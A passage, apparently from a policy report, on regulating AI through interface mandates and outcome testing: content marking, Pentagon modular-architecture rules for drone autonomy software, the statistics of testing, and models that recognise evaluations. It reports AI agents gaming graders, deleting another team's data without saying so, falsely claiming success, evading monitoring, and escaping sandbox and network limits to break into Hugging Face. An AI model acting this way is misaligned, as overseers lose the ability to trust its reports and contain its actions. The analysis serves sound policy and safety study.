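Tests from before Article 50 took effect suggest that voluntary marking didn't work well. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%.

Platforms often didn't tell viewers that content was AI-generated, even when it carried provenance marks. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same year, the publication Indicator tested more than 500 AI-generated posts on several big platforms and found that only about 30% were correctly labeled. Some of these platforms belong to companies that publicly support C2PA, so a lack of technical knowledge can't be the main reason for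 the missing labels.

Even a label that reaches people can mislead them. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and the UK. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline "false". Readers apparently treat a label about origin as a warning about accuracy. This would be unfair to a hotel that used AI to write a truthful description.

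When the EU tested its new icon for labeling AI content on users in several countries, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice than those without, according to Freshfields. But the code leaves the word optional, which looks like a mistake because "modified" describes the hotel's photo much better than "AI" alone.

### Open models and bad actors

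The usual objection to marking AI-generated content is that the people whose compliance matters most won't comply. A fraudster can run an open model without a watermark, strip the metadata or paraphrase the text, and no mandate can prevent this.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to open-source systems too, although enforcing it against an anonymous volunteer would be difficult. From January 2027, California will bar websites where people download models from knowingly offering a generative system that leaves out the required disclosures. WITNESS wanted stronger rules for open-weight models in the EU code, but Freshfields reports that the final version softened the model-level marking requirements. Neither approach affects copies people have already downloaded.

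The objection is much weaker for content that nobody is trying to disguise. Most people who make AI images use a popular service and keep its default settings. The hotel's marketing assistant probably isn't thinking about metadata. Marks can help booking sites, search engines and archives sort this ordinary material, even if they never help catch a determined criminal.

The greater danger is that people will trust whatever has no mark. Suppose a booking site has 1,000 photos, of which AI made or altered 300. Tools that add marks produced 240 of these, but only half the marks survive the upload, so the site can label 120 photos. Of the 880 unlabeled photos, about 20% (180) involve AI. If every AI tool added marks but half were still lost, that share would fall only to 18%. If the site preserved every mark but no more tools added them, it would fall to 8%.

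On these assumptions, requiring platforms to keep the marks is more useful than pursuing the last few developers who don't add them. EU law has the wrong priorities, since developers face large fines while platforms are only encouraged to keep the marks. The code's rule against removing marks doesn't solve this, because it covers signatories whose AI systems transform a marked file but not a website that only shrinks a photo. A duty on platforms is also a better interface mandate, because it requires no change to any model and a regulator can check compliance by uploading marked files and seeing whether the marks remain.

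Bad actors can also add AI watermarks to genuine content. A hotel could run a guest's real photo of a moldy bathroom through an AI tool that changes almost nothing, then point to the resulting watermark as proof that the guest faked the photo. The watermark shows only that the tool processed the file. A signed record from the guest's camera would be a good defense because it would show that the original existed before the hotel edited it.

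Signing genuine content is a more promising way to counter fraud than marking artificial content. An insurer that pays claims for damaged luggage could ask for photos with a valid camera signature and examine any others more closely, so a fraudster would gain nothing by removing the signature. The insurer would still need to accept photos from older phones that can't sign them, and a signing camera can still photograph a screen. A signature should therefore speed up a claim but not be required for payment.

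## Open-architecture mandates in defense procurement

The US military requires suppliers to build weapons from modules with documented interfaces, so that it can replace one part without replacing the whole weapon or returning to the original supplier. It calls this a modular open systems approach (MOSA). The Air Force has applied the approach to AI in uncrewed combat aircraft whose airframe and autonomy software can come from different companies.

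### What the statute requires

Congress passed the main rule in December 2016. Section 4401 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions*, requires major weapon programs that pass certain approval points after January 1, 2019 to use a modular approach "to the maximum extent practicable". In 2021 Congress extended the requirement to other defense programs. The stated aims are incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability, but not safety.

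The law first applied to "major system interfaces", which connect a platform such as an aircraft to a large component such as a radar, or connect two components or two platforms. The 2021 amendment replaced the term in section 4401 with "modular system interface", which the U.S. Code defines as a shared boundary between systems or components. The boundary can be mechanical, electrical or in software, so a bolt pattern and a data format both count. Neighboring sections of the law still use the older term.

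To define an interface, the program officer identifies the modules and the information they should exchange, and each military department works with the other departments, companies and standards bodies on the specifications. Before a major program can enter full development, a senior official must confirm in writing that it has clearly defined interfaces and that the government has arranged to obtain the intellectual property rights it needs. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development*, the official may instead find in writing that a modular approach isn't practicable.

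Congress also told the Defense Department to make suppliers deliver three things for each relevant software interface:

- a machine-readable description of its syntax, including how components validly pass values to each other
- a machine-readable account of how it relates to standards and interfaces the department already holds
- documentation that explains what each element means.

The explanation of what each field means is easy to undervalue. If a field called "altitude" gives height above sea level and a replacement autopilot reads it as height above the ground, the aircraft could fly into a hill even though every message passed a format check.

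The law doesn't require any particular communication standard. Congress ordered demonstrations of software that translates between incompatible interfaces, and asked whether such software would make strict common standards unnecessary. In December 2025, Congress removed a duty to use consensus-based standards wherever practicable. The U.S. Code's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces* now requires the documentation a third party needs to integrate its own component. Consensus standards remain one way to satisfy section 4401.

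This is close to the draft AI AGENT Act's approach and has the same drawback, since a newcomer has to pay for an adapter each time.

### Rights in the interface and the interior

An interface description is of little use to a buyer that can't show it to a rival supplier. The U.S. Code's *Proprietary Contractor Data and Rights in Technical Data* therefore gives the government stronger rights in data about a module's interfaces than in data about its internal design.

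| Technical data | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Module's interior | Government alone | Use and release the data without limit |
| Module's interior | Supplier alone | Keep the data within the government if the supplier insists, with exceptions such as emergency repair |
| Module's interior | Both | Whatever the two sides negotiate |
| Modular system interface | Supplier alone, or both | Share the data for government purposes, unless the Secretary of Defense decides to negotiate other terms |
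| Form, fit and function | Any of these | Release the data; the supplier can't restrict it |

Government purpose rights let the department give the data to other companies competing to supply a replacement, but those companies can't use it in their own commercial products. If the supplier paid for the whole interface, the department must negotiate reasonable compensation. The department must also identify the interface in both the solicitation and the contract, so it can't later claim that a point inside the module was an interface.

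The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023), a draft rule, distinguishes three layers of technical detail, each with different government rights. For a radar, the outermost layer would include its dimensions, connectors and message formats, and the government would have unlimited rights to these. The next layer, "interface implementation data", covers the detailed steps and conditions another company would need to replace the radar with a different one, which might include the order in which the radar and the aircraft's computer start up. The government would have only government-purpose rights to this layer. The third layer would include the algorithms that turn echoes into targets, which the supplier could still protect if it had paid for them itself.

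Suppliers and the department have reason to disagree about the middle layer. In *What Defense Innovators Need to Know About Defense Dept.’s Changes*, the law firm Fenwick advises companies to prepare to negotiate the level of modularity and how much data and code an interface needs. DeVecchio and Bell (2024), in *DOD's Proposed Data Rights Regulations*, object that the draft would harm developers of commercial software and undercut the department's pursuit of commercial innovation. These lawyers represent contractors, but their objection is reasonable, because a company that earns most of its revenue elsewhere may prefer losing a defense contract to giving competitors part of its code.

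The definitions have also taken a long time. The draft implements provisions from defense acts dating back to fiscal year 2012. The department proposed rules for some of them in 2016, suspended the work while an advisory panel considered data rights, and asked for comments again in November 2023.

### Autonomy software on combat aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. General Atomics built the YFQ-42 prototype, and Anduril built the YFQ-44. The Air Force is buying the aircraft separately from the AI that flies the mission. Taylor (2025) reports in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* that Colonel John Dayton called this "mission autonomy sold separately" at a conference in August 2025.

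The two products connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard that specifies how autonomy software exchanges data with an aircraft's systems. A-GRA keeps the autonomy software separate from the safety-critical flight software, so the Air Force can update the AI without changing the flight software. ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force is publishing its standards openly so that companies can design to them.

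In simplified terms, the autonomy software might request a new heading and altitude, and the flight software would calculate how to move the control surfaces. The same request could then work on either company's aircraft. The standard lets each supplier decide how its AI chooses the heading, which is the separation that modularity theory recommends.

On February 12, 2026, the Air Force announced that it had integrated A-GRA on both prototypes. RTX Collins software had begun semi-autonomous test flights on the YFQ-42, and Shield AI software had begun them on the YFQ-44, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. The table adds details and related flights from Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's website, and from NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command.

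| Aircraft | Autonomy software | Demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Atomics YFQ-42 | Collins Sidekick | Carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours |
| Anduril YFQ-44 | Shield AI Hivemind, then Anduril Lattice | Changed from one company's software to the other's during a single flight |
| Northrop Grumman Model 437 | Shield AI Hivemind, then Northrop Prism | Flew a patrol and target engagement maneuvers, then switched back to Northrop's software |
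| Two Navy BQM-177A target drones | Shield AI Hivemind | Defended patrol areas against simulated aircraft, under the direction of a virtual F/A-18 |

Open Arsenal also reports that Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown on both the General Atomics and the Anduril prototypes. This is better evidence for the interface than any single flight because it shows that neither program depends on one airframe. The website also claims that companies can move software between platforms "in hours rather than months," but this is harder to assess because the site gives no measured times.

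None of these flights shows that the AI makes good decisions in combat. Two programs could both exchange data with the aircraft correctly even if one of them misidentified a friendly jet as an enemy. A successful swap is much like a conformance test, so the Air Force needs other tests to choose between the programs.

For now, five companies are competing to supply the autonomy software, and the Air Force plans to choose the airframe and the software separately. Anduril makes both. It might know undocumented details of its own aircraft that would help its software outperform Shield AI's, much as a shopping platform could favor its own agent. Government ownership of the standard reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Flying rival software on Anduril's aircraft is a good way to check for it.

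The Air Force has continued to test the aircraft and software together. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* reported plans to try the aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that by October an F-22 fighter pilot had directed Anduril's aircraft in flight with high-level instructions.

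### What the auditors found

The combat aircraft program is a favorable example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the policy more broadly in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), reviewing 20 programs that started after Congress passed the relevant laws in 2016. Fourteen reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent. Others cited obstacles such as the extra cost and time of the design work.

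None of the 20 programs had formally analyzed the costs and benefits of using a modular design. The department's policy didn't explicitly require an analysis, and GAO had already found that program officials often concentrate on reducing the time and cost of acquisition. Suppose a modular design adds $60 million to development and saves $20 million on each upgrade, with an upgrade every four years. The program breaks even after 12 years, ignoring interest, but a manager judged on development costs would consider only the added $60 million.

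GAO chose the programs by service and acquisition method, so the 70% isn't an estimate for all US weapons. It is also based on what the programs reported. An earlier GAO review found that most programs reported using the approach but didn't consistently plan to verify it before decisions such as starting production. Discovering after such a decision that the interfaces didn't work would be expensive.

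The 2025 audit also found that most programs had left key elements out of their planning documents, and that the military departments hadn't worked out what staff and expertise they needed. Coordination between programs was weak too, so the department could miss savings from common parts. The Navy's use of its own version of A-GRA may test that coordination. If the two versions diverge, Shield AI will have to maintain its software for both.

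GAO made 14 recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. By August 2026 it had carried out three, each about written guidance or document reviews. In June a department representative told GAO that the department wasn't pursuing a method for estimating costs and would focus on putting modularity into its solicitations. The department also plans to move away from setting modularity requirements in policy and to have its leaders make clear that they expect every program to comply. That could work while those leaders care about modularity, but an expectation is much easier to drop than a rule.

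### Buying and regulating

The Defense Department has leverage that an AI regulator would lack, because it writes the interface into a contract and pays for the work. A supplier that dislikes the terms can decline to bid. An AI developer under a legal mandate could avoid it only by leaving the market, and would have to bear the cost of compliance itself or pass it on to customers.

A buyer can also adapt its demands to one program. The Air Force had two prototypes and a handful of software suppliers when it introduced A-GRA, and it could work through problems with each of them. A regulator would have to write one rule for thousands of services it had never examined. Its advantage over a buyer is that its rules also reach companies that do not want to sell to the government.

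The most important difference is that the buyer tests what it buys and does not treat compliance with the interface as proof that the aircraft is fit for use. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing runs the test programs that validated A-GRA, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026). The service can fly the software, put it on another aircraft, test the assembled system and refuse to buy if the results are poor.

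Defense procurement is therefore good evidence that an interface standard can make AI components replaceable, but weak evidence that it makes them safe, which was not a goal Congress set. Only 14 of 20 programs reported even partial use, although the customer controlled the budget, so a regulator that relies on companies' own statements may get no better compliance.

### Who draws the boundary

The statute's definition of a major component offers a useful principle for placing a boundary. The definition includes parts likely to change as technology or threats evolve and parts the government expects to replace. A-GRA follows this principle by separating the AI, which changes quickly, from flight software that should rarely change.

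The same separation has some value for safety. Flight software that stays under separate control could block a maneuver that would break the wings, whichever AI commanded it. A card limit does a similar job in the Lisbon booking. But flight software can't detect whether the AI has picked the wrong target.

Suppliers have reasons to prefer large modules, because a larger module gives the original supplier control over more future upgrades. Suppose a company sold an aircraft and its AI as one module, with documented interfaces only for radios and weapons. The company could comply with every interface requirement in its contract, and the Air Force would still need its cooperation to replace the AI.

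Congress is still arguing with contractors about control of technical data. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with a "right to repair" amendment, which would give the Defense Department the technical data it needs to maintain its equipment (Ripon Advance, *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The chairman's draft of the bill, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, also proposed changes to the modularity rule and to data rights. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) describes a conflict in which the military is pushing for technical data and companies fear losing revenue and control of their intellectual property.

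AI developers could use the same tactic, for example by bringing a sub-agent in-house so that its messages count as internal. The Defense Department's best protection is to name the interfaces in the solicitation, while companies are still competing for the contract. A regulator has no contract to award, so it would have to define the interfaces by what they do. A rule could cover every instruction that commits a customer's money, whether or not one company wrote the software on both sides. Developers could then no longer avoid the rule by bringing the sub-agent in-house, but the law would be setting standards for messages inside a single company's system.

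## Testing outcomes in place of rules for internals

The Air Force can fly an autonomy program, measure how well it performs and refuse to buy it. If the law had no rules for the internals of AI systems, a regulator would have to test systems, and reject those that fail, for every serious harm that interface standards don't prevent. Tests work well for common failures that are easy to score, but much less well for rare disasters, deliberate attacks and models that behave differently when they detect a test.

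### What a testing regime has to do

For the Lisbon booking agent, a full regime would have seven steps:

1. Choose the harms to test for, such as charges above the traveler's limit, leaked passport numbers and bookings that favor hotels paying commission.
2. Collect sample situations that resemble real requests, including awkward ones such as a hotel that adds fees at the last moment.
3. Set a threshold, such as fewer than one overcharge in 100,000 bookings.
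4. Run the agent against simulated hotels and score the results.
5. Let the company release the agent if it passes.
6. Count overcharges among real bookings.
7. If the count is too high, order refunds, impose a fine or suspend the agent until it passes again.

The company would decide how to repair the agent, since the regulator would have no say over its internals.

Outcome tests need a list of harms, since any harm left off it will go untested, and a threshold that defines failure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but was not publishing it. Outsiders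 therefore can't tell what result would count as a failure.

A test before release predicts how likely an AI system is to cause harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Counting harm after release, partly through incident reports, requires no prediction and includes situations that testers didn't imagine. But that evidence arrives only after people have been harmed, such as travelers who have lost money.

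### The record of performance standards

The US acid rain program shows how well a performance standard can work when the result is easy to measure. In 1990 Congress capped sulfur dioxide emissions from large power plants, starting in 1995. Each plant could install scrubbers, burn cleaner coal or buy allowances from plants that had cut more. Monitors in the smokestacks measured the gas continuously. Power plants' emissions fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 8.9 million in 2007.

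New Zealand had a much worse experience with buildings after it replaced detailed construction requirements in the early 1990s with a code that specified results, such as keeping water out. Builders adopted new wall claddings, some of which let in rain and trapped it against untreated timber. The frames rotted for years before many owners noticed. A 2009 report for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

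A smokestack monitor reveals a sulfur dioxide violation almost immediately, while a leaking wall can pass inspection and rot years later. Some harms from AI also show up quickly, such as an overcharge that appears on the traveler's next card statement. Others emerge slowly, such as a company's staff gradually losing the ability to check an agent's work, and a performance standard for those could fail for years without anyone noticing.

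### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn). If this equals 0.05, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that an agent overcharges in fewer than 1 in 100,000 bookings, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without an overcharge.

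| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate with ten million uses a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 every 100 days |

If a simulated booking costs a dollar to run and score, 300,000 trials cost $300,000, which a large developer can easily afford, but three billion trials would cost $3 billion. Even an agent that meets the 1 in 100,000 standard could overcharge 100 travelers a day.

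A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. An agent that fails once in a million bookings is ten times better than the standard requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. The regulator could instead allow one failure and require about 474,000 trials. Allowing unlimited retests would be a worse solution. An agent that fails once in 100,000 bookings has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if a developer submits 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

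### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the agent and its surroundings stay the same, and that the scorer catches every failure.

Scoring is the easiest of these to fix, but it still goes wrong. NIST's center for testing AI searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found agents that had looked up the answers or exploited flaws in the grader. If a scorer misses half of all failures, a tester needs 600,000 trials instead of 300,000.

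Trials can be far less independent than they look. A tester might write 1,000 booking requests and reword each one 300 times. If all versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has closer to 1,000 independent trials than 300,000, and seeing no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

Attackers choose their situations instead of drawing them at random, and they can keep trying, so a low average success rate is not reassuring. In a 2025 challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025), a security company, recorded 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4%. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported that attackers eventually broke all 50 agents tested, and that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. Models have improved since then. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, only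 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break. But if the attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then use the same attack on every copy of the agent. For deliberate attacks, a better threshold would be the time or money that a skilled team needs to break the system.

Direct testing of rare catastrophes is impossible for a different reason. Nobody can run three billion realistic trials of an agent with access to a hospital's records, and a single failure in a live trial would itself be a catastrophe. Testers have to look instead for precursors, such as an agent deleting files without permission, and judge how often a precursor would lead to catastrophe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful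 systems might try to undermine human control.

An accurate test result can become useless when conditions change. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so a regulator that tested them only alone would have missed the problem. In the large networks, failures clustered among neighbors, so those networks provided far fewer independent trials than they had agents.

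### Volkswagen's test detector

A manufacturer can also build a product to pass its test. US regulators used to measure exhaust from diesel cars mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software compared steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure with the values typical of that test. When they matched, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

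A different outcome test exposed the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Their 2014 results showed that two Volkswagen models far exceeded the emissions limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels.

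The Volkswagen case supports testing under real conditions, and the EU began requiring road tests in 2017. But US law also regulated cars' internals by banning "defeat devices" and requiring manufacturers to disclose software that changed how the emission controls worked. Without those rules, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars met the only standard that applied, the laboratory limit. A law that relied on outcome tests for AI would similarly need to ban systems designed to behave better in tests, which would be a rule about internals.

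It also wouldn't be enough. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detector deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

### Whether models recognize tests

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The usual score for this task is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the best score on agents' transcripts was 0.95. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

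In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They chose up to five questions for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main developers scored highest in its family. They also found that every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, so part of a score in this kind of measurement can reflect which model wrote the transcripts.

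According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the clues that a model is being tested include multiple-choice formats, benchmark questions the model remembers from training, and a context that seems designed to probe a particular ability. Testers can easily change the format, but it is much harder to hide the purpose of a scenario that tempts an agent to do something dangerous.

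A model that can recognize tests may not think about them unprompted, and evidence on how often models do so varies widely. Li and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models hardly ever mentioned being tested in its tests, but warned that they may notice without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that warning. It used the activations of six models, the numbers a model computes as it works, to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model.

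For a regulator, the important question is whether recognition changes behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes conflicting results:

| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) | Adjusted models' internal sense of being tested | Safety-related behavior changed, by different amounts and in different directions |
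| Schoen and colleagues (2025) | Added or removed reasoning about being tested | The rate of covert actions changed |
| Aranguri and Bloom (2026) | Compared behavior with and without stated awareness | Models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely |
| Knecht and colleagues (2026) | Added or removed stated awareness in open-weight reasoning models | Small effects at most |

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, offers a plausible explanation for the conflict. Awareness has several parts that researchers have to measure separately, so a model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. It is therefore hard to justify trusting every safety test less, or assuming that a new model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*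 (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences. In cybersecurity tests, every model that the UK's AI Security Institute examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). UK AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the automated monitor that found the cheating may have missed some. Models that try to game a test don't always succeed. Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completely misjudged what a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research measured in about 70% of the samples in which it tried to game the test.

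One remedy is to make tests more realistic, but realistic tests can cause harm. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes giving agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most of its testing around October 1.

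Another remedy is to adjust the model's activations during testing. Researchers trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use, a harmless version of Volkswagen's software. When they adjusted its activations to resemble those in ordinary use, it added type hints less often. This method requires access to the model's internals. A law could give testers that access and still leave developers free to build models as they like, but a strict ban on regulating internals would rule out such a law.

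### What the Frontier Hazard Tracker can measure

Despite these problems, behavioral tests can reveal large differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

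| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These results help a company choose an agent, and Gray Swan produced them without any rule about training methods. A regulator could use such a test to keep the worst agents away from sensitive work. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly.

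Setting a limit close to the better scores would be harder. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the law allowed 5%, this model would pass on its measured rate but fail if the regulator required the whole interval to be below the limit. Running one variant of each scenario five times would give 125 runs. Even if a model never cheated in 125 independent runs, that would rule out only cheating rates above about 2.4%, which is far higher than 1 in 100,000.

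Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to give agents a chance to cheat, and many ordinary tasks offer no such chance, so a rate of 0.8% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat 80,000 times in ten million uses. The ranking also depends on which harm is tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

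Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so its customers may care about its rankings. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that independence is a concern for the whole field, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the tester and charging the developer a fee.

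### The case against inferring safety from tests

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that no benchmark can establish in advance that an AI system is safe. They compare AI with cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because less deceleration means less force. A drug trial includes patients of different weights because biology suggests that weight affects the right dose. In both cases, regulators can use a causal theory to identify which test cases represent the rest.

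There is no such theory for deep learning models, which consist of billions of learned weights, so regulators don't know which features of a request matter. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a test for a talking toy in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". A model could pass by refusing requests with that word, then explain how to build a bomb to a child who leaves it out. They think publishing the training data and the architecture wouldn't solve this, because people still couldn't tell why the model responds as it does.

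Stanovsky and colleagues also answer the objection that testers could simply sample real conversations. Developers keep modifying a model until it passes, and a model selected this way may have learned quirks of the benchmark. They say this happens even when the test is hidden.

The argument proves less than its proponents claim, because random sampling doesn't require a causal theory. If testers draw bookings at random from real ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate for similar bookings, even if the model is opaque. Drug trials have likewise shown that medicines work before anyone knew why. Fresh cases and a limit on retests can also control overfitting. The toy's test is a bad sample, because children make many dangerous requests without the word "help".

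The argument is much stronger for situations that nobody can sample yet, such as an attack not yet invented or an agent's behavior with a tool released next year. In those situations, a tester needs a theory of how the model works, and today's theories are too weak to guarantee safety.

Stanovsky and colleagues want rules based on how a system is used. A person would oversee every decision in dangerous applications, while warning labels would suffice for games and spam filters. They therefore agree with the interface proposal that the law should leave internals alone, but they reject its reliance on tests. They acknowledge that the person overseeing decisions may become a "rubber stamp".

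### Monitoring and liability after release

Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, also thinks that nobody can foresee every task, tool and setting. Stoica proposes treating tests before release as a baseline, assessing behavior continuously afterward, and holding someone liable for harm. Anything illegal for a person would stay illegal when an AI system does it. Stoica co-founded Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, and could profit if evaluation were required.

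Continuous monitoring has a large statistical advantage. With ten million uses a day, 300,000 real uses take about 43 minutes, and they involve attackers, new tools and requests no tester thought of. A staged release limits the harm done while collecting this evidence. If a company first gives the agent to 1% of its users, it collects 300,000 uses in three days. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the agent would overcharge about three travelers in that time, compared with about 300 in a full release.

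But outcome testing requires someone to notice the failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2%, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. A user who trusted that summary would not have reported anything. Reviewing sessions this way requires access to their logs, and 8,600 sessions are too few to tell us much about failures rarer than about 1 in 3,000.

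Liability gives developers a reason to prevent such failures without a law that prescribes how. Stanovsky and colleagues object that punishment can't reform an AI system, but liability would fall on the company, which can change the system or withdraw it. Their better objection is that waiting for harm means accepting disasters such as thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before regulators tightened their rules.

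Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer worth $5 billion would lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, though insurers would have the same trouble estimating the risk of a disaster that has never occurred. For harms of that size, a regulator can't rely on a count of past failures and would probably need inspections inside the company as well.

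## Hazards that do not show at an interface

Tests and liability work only when someone can see what an AI system does, but some hazards arise before anyone outside the company can. A company can run a model on its own computers for months before release, use it to build the next one, have its weights stolen, or train it to pursue an objective that nobody notices. These hazards are the best argument against regulating only the interfaces. In July 2026, a company's internal use of an unreleased model led to a break-in at another company.

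### Internal deployment and the Hugging Face incident

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models, including a research model that it didn't plan to release. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions, communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

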